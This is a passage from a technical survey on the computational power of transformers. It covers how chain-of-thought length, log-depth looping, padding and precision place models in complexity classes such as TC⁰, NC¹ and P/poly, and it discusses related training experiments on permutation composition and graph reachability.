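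Showing that a task needs a long chain is much harder. Amiri and colleagues explain that proving a task needs a quadratic chain would also show that a Turing machine with several tapes needs more than linear time for it. Researchers have found such proofs extremely difficult even for NP-complete problems, the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

### Simulating a circuit one gate at a time

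Li and colleagues related written steps to circuit gates instead of Turing machine steps. They proved that a transformer of constant depth and constant precision can simulate any circuit of polynomial size T(n) by writing T(n) tokens. The transformer's vectors need only O(log n) entries.

The construction numbers the inputs and gates so that each gate comes after everything it depends on. Each written token is the value of one gate, 0 or 1. In a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", for example, gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 takes the AND of input 2 and gate 3. On the input 01, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4, which is the answer.

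The positional encoding tells the model what to compute at each step. It stores the current position's own number in binary, the numbers of the next gate's two inputs, and a bit c that is 0 if the next gate is NOT and 1 if it is AND. The model has two layers. Attention in the first layer fetches the value a of one input, and attention in the second fetches the value b of the other. A feedforward network then computes

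relu(1 − a − c) + relu(a + b + c − 2),

where relu replaces negative numbers with 0. When c = 0 this equals 1 − a, which is NOT a. When c = 1 it equals 1 only if a and b are both 1. For inputs and gates numbering a million in total, 20 bits are enough for each number and the vectors have 66 entries.

Unlike the layer-norm hash, this lookup works with ordinary softmax attention and very coarse arithmetic. In the smallest version, numbers run from −3.75 to 3.75 in steps of 0.25, and any sum outside that range is set to the nearer end. The attention score for a pair of positions starts at 0. For each binary digit of the two position numbers, the model adds 3.75 if the digits match or subtracts 3.75 if they differ, then subtracts 3.75 in either case. A matching digit therefore takes the score from 0 up to 3.75 and back to 0. A differing digit takes it to −3.75, and it is at −3.75 again after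 every later digit, whether or not that digit matches. The exponential of −3.75 is about 0.02, which rounds to 0, so every position except the exact match gets zero weight.

The model must write the value down for this construction to work, because the value then re-enters at the input layer and the model can use all its layers again to compute the next gate.

### Why the result concerns P/poly

The positional encoding stores the circuit's wiring, which can be completely different for each input length n, so the weights depend on n. With polynomially many written tokens, these models solve exactly the problems in P/poly, the class of problems solvable by polynomial-size circuits that need not be uniform across input lengths.

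P/poly contains P and some problems that no computer can solve, such as deciding, for an input of length n, whether the n-th computer program ever halts. A circuit for length n can have that one-bit answer built in. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem excludes such problems by requiring a single transformer to handle all lengths, so it gives exactly P.

The gate construction still describes what is possible at any one length. It also helps prove, without any unproven assumption, that written steps add power to models with constant precision. Li and colleagues place such models in AC⁰, which provably can't compute parity, when they write no chain or only a logarithmically long one, but show that they can compute parity with a linear chain. At logarithmic precision, the corresponding separation depends on a conjecture, because no one has ruled out that a single pass can compute everything in P/poly.

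### Experiments from 2024

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers of various depths from scratch, with vectors of 512 entries and eight attention heads. Each run lasted up to a million steps, with 64 newly generated examples per step. There were four tasks:

- **Modular addition:** adding a list of numbers modulo 7 (or modulo 2), which is in TC⁰.
- **Permutation composition:** multiplying out permutations of five objects, including the odd ones.
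- **Iterated squaring:** starting from a number r and squaring it n times modulo p. For suitable p, cryptographers assume that no parallel method is much faster than n successive squarings.
- **Circuit value:** evaluating a random circuit.

They trained some models to give only the answer and others to write the intermediate results first. In a third condition, called *hint*, models were trained with the intermediate results as extra labels but didn't write them out and read them back. Comparing the three conditions separates the benefit of serial computation from the benefit of more informative training data.

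On permutation composition, only the models with a chain did well. Those without one mostly got about 20 per cent right, no better than guessing a digit from 1 to 5. On iterated squaring, a chain was enough even for a one-layer model. Across the three serial tasks, the chain always beat both alternatives, and by a wide margin in shallow models. On modular addition, shallow models with hints could handle inputs of moderate length, as expected for a task in TC⁰, but the chain was still better on long inputs.

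The scoring was stricter for the models with a chain, because an answer counted only if the model got every token of the chain right. The comparison with hints is good evidence that rereading intermediate results helps in itself. The squaring task is weaker evidence about inherently serial problems, because its moduli were primes below 1,000, which don't meet the conditions of the cryptographic assumption.

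### Lower bounds on chain length

These constructions show that a certain number of steps is enough. Amiri and colleagues proved that some tasks need at least a certain number, without relying on a conjecture such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. Their proofs apply to transformers with unique hard attention, where each head reads only the highest-scoring position. The proofs hold even if the transformer differs for each input length and uses vectors of any width and any positional encoding, as long as the number of layers and heads stays bounded.

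| Task | Lower bound on the chain | Best chain they construct | What the chain contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | Order N | Order N | The parity after each bit |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | Order N | Order N log N, for the whole product | A multiplication by Fourier transform |
| Median of N numbers | Order N | Order N | The lower half of the numbers, in order |
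| Reachability with E edges and V vertices | Order E log V | Order E log V | A breadth-first search |

The constructions match the bounds except for a logarithmic factor in multiplication. The school method of multiplying would take about N² steps. The bound for reachability holds even for a family of acyclic graphs that encode parity, for which the problem is in TC⁰. One way to encode parity is to give each bit two vertices, for "even so far" and "odd so far", so that a 0 keeps the path on the same side and a 1 moves it to the other.

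A model can need far fewer than N written steps even when all N bits matter and each head reads only one position, because the position a head reads can depend on the whole input. To check whether N bits are all 1, for example, a single head can attend to a 0 if there is one and to a 1 otherwise. The bit it reads is the answer, so the model needs no written steps.

The proof adapts random restrictions, a technique that complexity theorists developed for constant-depth circuits. It first fixes a small share of the input bits so that, in the pass over the input, every vector in the model depends on at most c of the remaining free bits, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on N. The proof then goes through the written tokens in order. For each attention head, it finds the position that could reach the highest score and fixes up to c more bits so that it does. The head then always reads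 the same value. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing one written token takes at most c·H·L bits.

If the chain is much shorter than the input, this procedure fixes every written token, including the answer, while most of the input is still free. Suppose 90,000 of 100,000 bits are free at the start and fixing each token requires setting at most 100 of them. After 500 tokens, at least 40,000 bits are still free, and none of them can affect the answer. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so a 500-token chain can't compute it. The same argument rules out any chain shorter than 900 tokens, since it would also leave some bits free.

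Amiri and colleagues extend this to all regular languages. If a regular language is in AC⁰, a transformer with unique hard attention can recognise it without writing any steps. Otherwise, it needs a chain of order N steps. The yes-or-no version of the A₅ task isn't in AC⁰, so these models need a chain of that length for it.

### Why the attention assumption matters

Real transformers use softmax attention, which can count by averaging over many positions. A single pass with unique hard attention is limited to AC⁰, but averaging raises the limit to TC⁰, which contains parity, multiplication and the median. Li and colleagues show that with logarithmic precision and vectors of polynomial size, one pass can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit. Such a model needs no written steps for these three tasks, so the linear bounds don't apply to it.

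Amiri and colleagues reply that TC⁰ is too optimistic a guide to what transformers learn. They cite work by Hahn and Rofin on sensitivity, the number of single-bit changes to the input that would alter the answer. In all four tasks, sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The weights that compute such functions must be set very precisely, and ordinary training rarely finds them for long inputs.

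Their experiments used softmax attention. Without a chain, models did no better than chance at reachability on all but very small graphs, while a chain containing a full breadth-first search gave perfect accuracy on graphs of up to 35 vertices. In multiplication without a chain, errors clustered in the middle digits, which are the most sensitive. For parity on up to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third running parity, but not when the gaps were much larger. For the median, even leaving out every second number sometimes caused failures.

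Given these results, it is reasonable to expect that trained models need chains that grow linearly with input length, but this is not proven. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether some other kind of attention allows shorter chains that a model can also learn. Their bounds also concern the worst input of each length, so a shorter chain could be enough for most inputs.

### The token budget of a verifier

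A generative verifier that writes a rationale before its verdict is a transformer with a chain of thought, so the same bounds apply to it. If its rationale is always about 200 tokens long, or grows only logarithmically with the length of the material it checks, its verdicts stay in TC⁰. A check that requires serial work outside TC⁰ needs a rationale that grows faster than logarithmically.

The tokens also have to carry intermediate results. A chain of identical dots, even a polynomially long one, leaves a constant-depth transformer in TC⁰. Amiri and colleagues prove that with unique hard attention, parity would take more than polynomially many dots, compared with about N informative tokens. A long rationale that restates the question and comments on the answer's style may therefore be no more useful than a short one.

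Suppose a verifier has to check a claim, given without working, about where five objects end up after a list of swaps. Every even permutation of five objects is a product of at most four swaps, so this is asymptotically as hard as the A₅ task. The straightforward method is to write down the order of the objects after each swap. The table compares several token budgets. The first three include one token for the verdict, and the last is 20·log₂ n tokens.

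| Swaps | One token per order | Each order as five digits in brackets | One token per three swaps | Logarithmic allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 71 | 5 | 66 |
| 100 | 101 | 701 | 35 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 7,001 | 335 | 199 |

At 10 and 100 swaps, the logarithmic allowance is more than enough for a verifier that uses one token per order. At 1,000 swaps, it covers only a fifth of the chain. A larger multiple of log n would still fall short once the chain is long enough.

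Recording only every third order saves two thirds of the tokens, but each pass then has to combine three swaps. There are 120 possible orders and 10 possible swaps, so a lookup table would need 120,000 entries, and ten times as many for each further swap in the group. With a fixed group size, the chain still grows linearly with n. If the model's width may grow polynomially with n, the groups can grow like log n, and the chain then grows only like n/log n. Outside the hard-attention model, the chain therefore doesn't have to grow linearly in principle.

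Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can track n swaps in a single pass, which comes to 21 layers for 10 swaps, 33 for 100 and 45 for 1,000. A deep enough model with ideal weights could therefore check all three lists without writing anything, so a particular verifier need not fail at exactly 1,000 swaps. But if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, any fixed model with a fixed or logarithmic budget has some length beyond which it can't check every list correctly.

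Allowing enough steps doesn't guarantee a correct check either, because the model can make a mistake at each one. If each written order has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of being right when the previous one is right, the whole chain is right about 99 per cent of the time for 10 swaps, 90 per cent for 100, and 37 per cent for 1,000.

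## Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input

The A₅ task takes about n written steps because each step multiplies one more permutation into the running product. But composition is associative, so a model can instead multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on until one product is left. This takes about log₂ n rounds. Each round uses the results of the one before, so a transformer that works this way needs more layers for longer inputs. The increase is small, because going from a thousand tokens to a million only raises the number of rounds from 10 to 20.

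Merrill and Sabharwal, in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly, can compute in this way. With log₂ n repetitions, rounded up, it can recognise every regular language and decide reachability in directed graphs. The claim that these tasks need growing depth still rests on unproven conjectures. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) points out that it isn't known whether TC⁰ contains all regular languages.

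### Different weights for every length

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) brought the pairing idea to transformers in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. They considered finite automata, in which each input symbol acts as a function from states to states. A recurrent network starts from one state and applies the functions in order. Liu and colleagues instead had the transformer compose the functions, which doesn't require knowing the state.

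In the first layer, every position combines its function with that of the position just before it. Each position then looks two positions back in the second layer, four in the third and eight in the fourth. After three layers each position holds the combined effect of the last eight symbols, and after ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers it holds the effect of every symbol up to that point. Extra positions in front of the input hold the function "go to the starting state", so each position ends up with the correct state. For an automaton with |Q| states, the network needs only two attention heads per layer and vectors with 2|Q| + 2 entries, or 12 entries for following one object among five places.

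The difficulty is getting a head to find the position it should read. The construction places position t on a circle at the angle πt/n. In each layer, one head reads the current position, and the other finds the earlier one by rotating its keys by an angle that matches the look-back distance. That angle depends on both the layer and n, so every length needs its own weights. The points on the circle also move closer together as n grows, and softmax attention needs larger weights to tell them apart. With 60 states, Liu and colleagues' bound on the size of the weights is about 34,000 for n = 1,024, and it grows slightly faster than n. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids high precision by representing each position with a vector of about log n entries, but its layers also differ from one another.

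This left open whether a single set of weights could work at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal also doubted that a standard transformer could carry out the construction, because the construction relies on unusual positional encodings and leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output.

### Eight permutations in three rounds

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* arranges the products in a binary tree. For example, the input could be a sequence of eight permutations, each either σ₀ or σ₁ from the earlier illustration of the A₅ task. We can write each permutation as five digits that show where it sends places 1 to 5, in order, so σ₀ is 21435 and σ₁ is 32541.

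| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 21435 | 32541 | 32541 | 21435 | 32541 | 32541 | 21435 | 32541 |
| After round 1 | | 23451 | | 41532 | | 52143 | | 23451 |
| After round 2 | | | | 15324 | | | | 13254 |
| After round 3 | | | | | | | | 14235 |

The entry 23451 at position 2 is the combined effect of the first two permutations. An object at place 1 moves to 2 and stays there, and an object at place 2 moves to 1 and then to 3, so the first two digits are 2 and 3. In round 2, position 4 combines the results for inputs 1–2 and 3–4, and in round 3, position 8 combines the two halves.

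Following a single object confirms the answer. The object that starts at place 2 goes to places 1, 3, 5, 5, 1, 3, 4 and 4, and the second digit of 14235 is 4.

Each multiplication is a table lookup in a feedforward network. For A₅ the table has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, and it is the same at every level of the tree.

### One block for every length

Repeated layers have the same weights in every round, so the weights can't set a different look-back distance for each round. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by marking some positions as active. All positions start active. In each round, every active position multiplies its product by that of the nearest active position to its left, then counts the active positions up to and including itself and stays active only if the count is even.

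In the example, the counts in the first round are 1 to 8, so positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 stay active. Their counts in the next round are 1 to 4, so positions 4 and 8 remain, and after the third round only position 8 is left. The rule is the same for every round and every input length.

Testing whether a count is even means dividing it by 2, and most of the technical work goes into showing that a transformer can divide. A seven-layer block can find the quotient and remainder of any whole number up to the current position. At position 8 with divisor 3, for example, attention first finds the nearest multiple of 3 at or before position 8, which is 6, so the quotient is 2. To get the remainder, another head attends to the positions with the same quotient except position 6, which leaves positions 7 and 8. Position 7 holds a 1 and position 8 holds a 0, so their average is ½, and the layer-norm hash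 turns ½ into the remainder 2. A final lookup lets a position retrieve the quotient and remainder for another number, such as its count of active positions.

Residual connections would make a repeated layer add new values to those from the previous round, so the construction clears each memory cell by adding the negative of the old value. This works because the model stores numbers as layer-norm hashes, which always have length 1. Layer normalisation therefore doesn't change a hash when a later layer reads it, and that layer can subtract exactly what is there.

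When the input length isn't a power of two, some products have no partner to be multiplied with. With six permutations, positions 2, 4 and 6 are active after the first round, and position 6 drops out after the second. At that point, an end marker takes in the product of inputs 5–6. It later multiplies this on the left by the product of inputs 1–4, which keeps the order correct.

The looped version has 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers: eight per round, eight for one more round in which the end marker collects the last product, and one to check whether the final state is accepting. If the layers can differ, each can have its round number built in, so a single layer can compute which positions are active. This reduces the total to 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5.

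| Input length | Rounds | Layers if looped | Layers if they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 33 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 89 | 45 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 169 | 85 |

The looped model uses twice as many layers but stores only 17 of them, whatever the length of the input. It works with ordinary causal masking and any positional encoding that distinguishes the first token from the rest. Like the simulation of Turing machines by written steps, the construction assumes attention that averages over only the highest-scoring positions, a modified form of layer normalisation, and precision that grows with log n.

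The same tree works for any associative operation. If b layers can combine two items, then about b·log₂ n layers can combine n of them. This covers multiplying n Boolean matrices of a fixed size. It isn't clear that log depth is enough to multiply even two matrices if their entries are integers or their size grows with n.

### Finding paths by doubling

Reachability has a similar solution. Suppose the model has already computed, for every pair of vertices, whether a path of at most four edges connects them. Any path of at most eight edges splits at a middle vertex into two such paths, so one more round doubles the path length the model can check.

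Let Bᵣ(i, j) be 1 if the graph has a path of at most 2ʳ edges from i to j, and 0 otherwise. The recursion that Merrill and Sabharwal use is

B₀(i, j) = 1 if i = j or there is an edge from i to j,

Cᵣ₊₁(i, k, j) = Bᵣ(i, k) ∧ Bᵣ(k, j),

Bᵣ₊₁(i, j) = 1 if Cᵣ₊₁(i, k, j) = 1 for at least one k,

where ∧ means "and" and k is the possible midpoint. A path that never revisits a vertex has fewer than n edges, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds are enough. On a chain of eight vertices with edges 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8, the recursion takes three rounds:

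| Round | Longest path covered | Vertices found from vertex 1 | Pairs with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | 1–2 | 15 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 1–3 | 21 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 1–5 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 1–8 | 36 |

Vertex 8 is seven edges from vertex 1. The last round finds the connection through vertex 4, which is three edges from the start and four from the end, and through vertex 5, which is four from the start and three from the end. The value for the path from 8 to 1 stays at 0.

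The transformer stores the values of B and C in separate tokens. The input begins with the adjacency matrix, which has one token for each of the n² ordered pairs (i, j). Next, n³ blank padding tokens follow, one for each triple (i, k, j), and the start and end vertices come last. For eight vertices, there are 64 matrix tokens and 512 padding tokens.

Each round takes two layers. In the first, the padding token for (i, k, j) uses two attention heads to read B(i, k) and B(k, j), and stores 1 if both are 1. In the second, the matrix token for (i, j) averages over the n padding tokens that share its i and j. The average is 0 if no midpoint works and at least 1/n otherwise, so the layer only has to check whether it exceeds 1/(2n). For vertices 1 and 8 in the third round, two of the eight midpoints work, so the average is 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.0625.

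The model uses 17 layers for preparation before the loop starts. Most of these use the division procedure to work out which pair or triple each token stands for. One final layer looks up the answer, so the total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, or 24 for the eight-vertex chain.

Log-depth circuits whose gates have only two inputs can't do this unless NC¹ = NL. Log-depth transformers have an advantage over such circuits because a single attention layer can combine values from all n midpoints at once. But they are still within TC¹, so they can't solve Horn-clause satisfiability or any other P-complete problem unless NC = P.

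Merrill and Sabharwal left open whether log depth is also enough to recognize context-free languages and evaluate Boolean formulas. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) has since shown that log depth alone is enough to evaluate the formulas, and that log depth with padding is enough to recognize the languages. In trained models, looping and padding brought only modest benefits on some context-free languages.

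### What a fixed number of layers guarantees

Most deployed models have a fixed number of layers. For a model with d layers, suitable weights exist for every input length whose layer count is at most d. The table gives these lengths for 32 and 80 layers, typical depths for models with about 7 and 70 billion parameters.

| Layers | Regular languages, layers that differ | Regular languages, looped | Reachability |
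|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 tokens | 4 tokens | 128 vertices |
| 80 | 262,144 tokens | 256 tokens | about 2.1 billion vertices |

Merrill and Sabharwal obtained the higher figures mentioned earlier for regular languages, 107 and about 440,000 tokens, by solving 4·log₂ n + 5 = d without rounding the logarithm up. But a tree over 107 tokens has seven rounds, not 6.75, and needs 33 layers, while 440,000 tokens need 19 rounds and 81 layers. Both models are one layer short. The formal corollary in the same paper allows for rounding and gives about 54 and 220,000 tokens, slightly less than the layer count supports. The graph figures are unaffected because 128 and 2.1 billion are exact powers of two.

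The figure of 2.1 billion vertices has little practical meaning, though, because the number of padding tokens grows with the cube of the vertex count. A graph with 128 vertices needs about 2.1 million padding tokens, and one with 2.1 billion would need about 10²⁸. The construction also uses some heads that can look ahead in the text, which most language models don't have.

The depth is known to suffice for these input lengths, but a 32-layer model might handle much longer inputs with a better construction. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n layers are necessary and sufficient, but the theorems establish only that log n layers are sufficient. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, the depth has to grow, but it might grow more slowly than log n. For example, a model whose width increases with n could combine more than two permutations per round and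 so need fewer rounds.

Adding depth still compares well with adding width or written steps. Under the same conjecture, a constant-depth transformer cannot solve the A₅ task with polynomial width or with only logarithmically many written steps.

### How much depth trained networks need

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* points out that the theorems don't address whether training finds suitable weights. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this by training transformers on 100 million A₅ sequences to give the running product at every position. In one series of networks, they fixed the width at 512 and varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers in steps of three. In the other, they fixed the depth at 6 layers and used widths of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024. For each setting they recorded n, the last position at which the best network was at least 95 per cent accurate.

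Training directly on long sequences failed. Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that errors on early tokens make the training signal from later ones too noisy, so they started with sequences of two permutations and doubled the length in stages.

The number of layers d and the width w then followed two simple relationships:

d = 4.8·log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2·log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

r² measures how closely the points fit the line, with 1 for a perfect fit. Under the first formula, adding about five layers doubles the input length a network can handle. Under the second, doubling the width adds only about seven tokens. At 6 layers, widening the network from 128 to 1,024 raises the maximum length from about 9 tokens to 30, whereas at width 512, going from 6 to 24 layers raises it from about 23 to 313. Reaching 313 tokens through width alone would take a width of around 2⁴⁹, if the formula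 held that far.

Merrill and Sabharwal see a close match between theory and practice, since the slope of 4.8 is near the 4 in their construction with differing layers. This construction is the right comparison because the trained networks weren't looped. But the total number of layers doesn't match.

| Length, from the fit | Trained network | Construction of Merrill and Sabharwal | Construction of Liu and colleagues |
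|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 6 layers | 25 layers | 5 layers |
| 55 | 12 layers | 29 layers | 6 layers |
| 132 | 18 layers | 37 layers | 8 layers |
| 313 | 24 layers | 41 layers | 9 layers |

The trained networks used far fewer layers than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction and more than Liu and colleagues' construction, which uses a somewhat different architecture. One valid construction has a slope of 4 and the other a slope of 1, so the measured slope of 4.8 gives little evidence about which algorithm the networks learned. The finding that depth grows logarithmically is better supported. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* takes this growth as a sign that training on some automata may require logarithmic depth.

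Some details of the experiment also call for caution. Only the best run counted for each setting, and the number of runs ranged from three to eight, with the most at 24 layers, so the deepest networks had more chances to do well. Batch sizes and maximum training lengths also varied. The width formula is based on four points and covers only very short sequences, so it can't distinguish exponential growth from other kinds of rapid growth.

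The experiment also used only the A₅ task, so it can't show whether the need for depth begins at the boundary of TC⁰. Merrill and colleagues' earlier results on A₄ × ℤ₅ suggest it may not.

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* provides more direct evidence about the learned algorithm. It fine-tuned pretrained language models on a million sequences of 100 permutations. Some models behaved as if they were combining permutations in a tree. Others seemed to first work out whether the overall permutation was odd or even, then use a tree for the rest. The tests could rule out some algorithms but couldn't prove that a model used a particular one.

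Learning to handle one length is also easier than learning a rule that works for every length. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, including A₅, using sequences of length 100. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of that length, although training was unstable. But on parity and on matching brackets, accuracy fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while a recurrent network stayed at 100 per cent. The transformers trained on parity also failed on sequences with an unusual number of ones. They may have learned to count the ones and memorised which counts are even, which would leave them with no answer for a count they had never seen.

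### When training finds the connectivity algorithm

Small transformers often fail to learn reachability at all. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson trained four-layer networks on up to 65,536 examples per task. As the graphs grew, the networks failed at both directed and undirected reachability, even when the test graphs were the same size as the training graphs. Larger networks didn't learn a method that carried over from small graphs to bigger ones, and five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off also failed.

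Theory predicts this for constant depth. But these networks also failed on some tasks that constant-depth circuits can solve, such as checking whether a given edge is in the graph. Across all the tasks, Altabaa and colleagues found that predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success, because training may not find a solution even when one exists.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, examined why training fails to find the algorithm. They trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs with 20 vertices, where each possible edge had an 8 per cent chance of being present. The models had to predict whether a path connected each pair of vertices. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none completely right when the graphs consisted of two separate chains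 of ten vertices or two separate cliques (groups in which every vertex is linked to every other). Adding layers and changing other training settings didn't help.

Too little depth doesn't explain these failures. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified attention-only transformer in which each vertex has one token, containing its row of the adjacency matrix A. A has ones on its diagonal, so entry (i, j) of Aᵏ is positive exactly when a path of at most k edges connects vertices i and j. Attention multiplies three copies of what the model has computed so far, as queries, keys and values, so the highest power goes from A to A³ in the first layer and to A⁹ in the second.

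With L layers, the simplified model can solve connectivity on every graph whose diameter (the largest distance between two connected vertices) is at most 3ᴸ. If no weight is negative, it fails on some graphs of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. In experiments where weights could be negative, two-layer models were more than 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9 edges. Two layers should therefore have been enough for a chain of ten vertices, which has a diameter of 9.

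By this count, the undirected version of the eight-vertex chain also needs two layers, compared with 24 in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction. The difference comes mostly from the input format. In Ye and colleagues' model, each vertex starts with a full list of its neighbours in one vector, so the model needs neither padding nor layers to work out which token stands for which pair. But the model's width has to grow with the number of vertices.

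Training goes wrong because the model can learn an easier method. Under a symmetry assumption, which the trained models approximately met, the weights split into two parts. One part computes powers of A, and the other predicts a connection whenever both vertices have many neighbours, whether or not a path joins them. This second method is a heuristic that works well on random graphs but fails on two separate cliques, where every vertex has many neighbours but no path leads from one clique to the other.

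The training data determines which part prevails. Two vertices 12 edges apart are connected, but a two-layer model can't find the path, so only the heuristic can reduce the error on that pair. Graphs with disconnected components weaken the heuristic, because it predicts connections that don't exist. In one training run of 10,000 steps, both parts grew for about the first 200, and then the heuristic shrank and the algorithm made up more of the model. If too many training graphs have connected vertices too far apart for the model to find the path, the heuristic grows instead.

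The remedy is to leave those graphs out of the training data. When Ye and colleagues trained the standard two-layer transformer only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it learned to handle the separate chains and did better on the cliques. Including a small share of graphs above that limit did no harm, but training only on graphs that were too easy did. A one-layer model trained only on diameters up to 2 failed on chains of length 3, although one layer can handle a diameter of 3. Adding depth may therefore not help unless the training data also includes graphs that need the extra depth. The proofs about training cover only the simplified model with non-negative, symmetric weights, so the evidence for standard transformers comes from experiments on small graphs.

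More layers can also let a model look further ahead as it writes out a search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies models that write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches a dead end and then backtracks. Two layers are enough to choose the next vertex at every step. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model can also check whether the target lies within 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ edges before it chooses a branch, which is 5 edges for 5 layers and 129 for 10. The width again grows with the number of vertices.

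Ma and Sojoudi proved that a two-layer model trained on suitably chosen searches learns the method and applies it correctly to new graphs. They have no such proof for the deeper models, whose look-ahead they built by hand. They also don't claim that look-ahead always shortens the search, because the target may be too far away to detect.

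## Looping with padding compared with written steps

The log-depth algorithm for reachability uses both extra rounds and n³ blank padding tokens that hold intermediate results. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens and a constant number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. If they also repeat a block of layers about (log n)ᵈ times, they can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, so d = 2 means about 400 rounds, while a chain of thought as long as the input means a million steps.

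### Padding at constant depth

Padding alone, like a chain of identical dots, leaves a constant-depth transformer in TC⁰, because it increases the circuit's size only polynomially and doesn't change its depth.

Until 2025, it was an open question whether padding lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰. On an input of length n, one attention layer compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC⁰ circuit may have n⁵ gates. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) conjecture that unpadded transformers of reasonable size can't solve some problems in TC⁰, unless circuits of some fixed polynomial size are enough for all of them.

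Merrill and Sabharwal's proof describes problems with logical formulas instead of circuits. Barrington, Immerman and Straubing showed in 1990 that uniform TC⁰ contains exactly the properties of strings that a certain logic can express. Its formulas can check which letter is at position i, compare two positions, and use "and", "or", "not" and the quantifiers "for some i", "for every i" and "for most pairs (i, j)". The transformer has one padding token for each way of assigning positions to the formula's variables, so k variables need nᵏ tokens.

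For example, this formula states that some position holds an *a* and every later position holds a *b*:

∃i ( a(i) ∧ ∀j ( j ≤ i ∨ b(j) ) ).

With the string *babb* there are four positions and two variables, so the model needs 16 padding tokens, one for each pair (i, j). It evaluates the formula from the inside out:

1. Each token evaluates "j ≤ i or b(j)" for its own pair. This is false only for (1, 2), because position 2 comes after position 1 and holds an *a*.
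2. For "every j", each token averages over the four tokens with the same i. The average is 3/4 for i = 1 and 1 for the others. The threshold is 7/8, so only i = 1 fails.
3. Each token adds the condition a(i), which leaves only i = 2.
4. For "some i", each token averages over the four tokens with the same j. The average is 1/4, which exceeds the threshold of 1/8, so the formula is true.

The quantifier "for most pairs" works the same way, with an average over all n² pairs and a threshold of ½. The number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested, not on the length of the string. But a formula with five variables needs ten billion padding tokens for a string of length 100.

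Earlier attempts stalled on an operation that reads the j-th binary digit of i, which is part of the usual logic for TC⁰. The quantifier over pairs makes that operation unnecessary. The construction lets every position attend to the whole sequence, but a model that can attend only backward can simulate it with one extra copy of the sequence, made of padding, for each layer.

### Width and precision

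A constant-depth transformer also stays within TC⁰ when its width is polynomial, even if every number has polynomially many bits. Svete and colleagues point out that such a model still performs only a constant number of attention operations, each of which a constant-depth circuit can compute. The extra width only gives the model more room to store results.

Precision affects what padded transformers can compute. Svete and colleagues define a model's volume as the number of entries in each vector times the number of bits in each entry. To tell n positions apart, a model needs volume that grows like log n. For a million positions, 20 bits are enough, and a model could store them as 20 one-bit entries or one 20-bit entry. If the number of entries grows with n and the precision stays constant, padded transformers reach exactly AC⁰. If the precision grows, they reach exactly TC⁰, even with a constant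 number of entries. TC⁰ is provably larger than AC⁰, which can't compute parity. The difference arises because numbers of constant precision can't hold a count that grows with the input. Raising precision beyond order log n doesn't let the transformers compute anything more.

These results hold for both softmax and hard attention. Lowering the softmax temperature, the number that divides the attention scores before the exponential, brings softmax closer to hard attention, and rounding can then make the two match exactly. The right temperature depends on the input length n, so Svete and colleagues let the weights vary with n, provided that a machine with O(log n) memory can compute them. They leave open whether a softmax transformer with one set of weights for all lengths can do the same. They also use fixed-point numbers and caution that their results may not hold for floating-point arithmetic,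 which most real models use.

### How loops reach TCᵈ and NC

A padded transformer looped (log n)ᵈ times can solve only problems in TCᵈ, because each round is a TC⁰ circuit and the rounds together form a circuit with depth of order (log n)ᵈ. Merrill and Sabharwal show that it can solve every problem in TCᵈ, because it can convert each one into a complete problem for the class and then solve that problem.

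The conversion produces a new text that may be much longer than the input, and padding provides the space for it. The first layers compute all the symbols of the new text in parallel, each in its own block of padding tokens. Later layers attend only to the last token of each block, so they can treat the new text as their input.

The proof has three stages:

1. A padded transformer of constant depth can carry out any conversion that a first-order formula can describe, because these are all in TC⁰.
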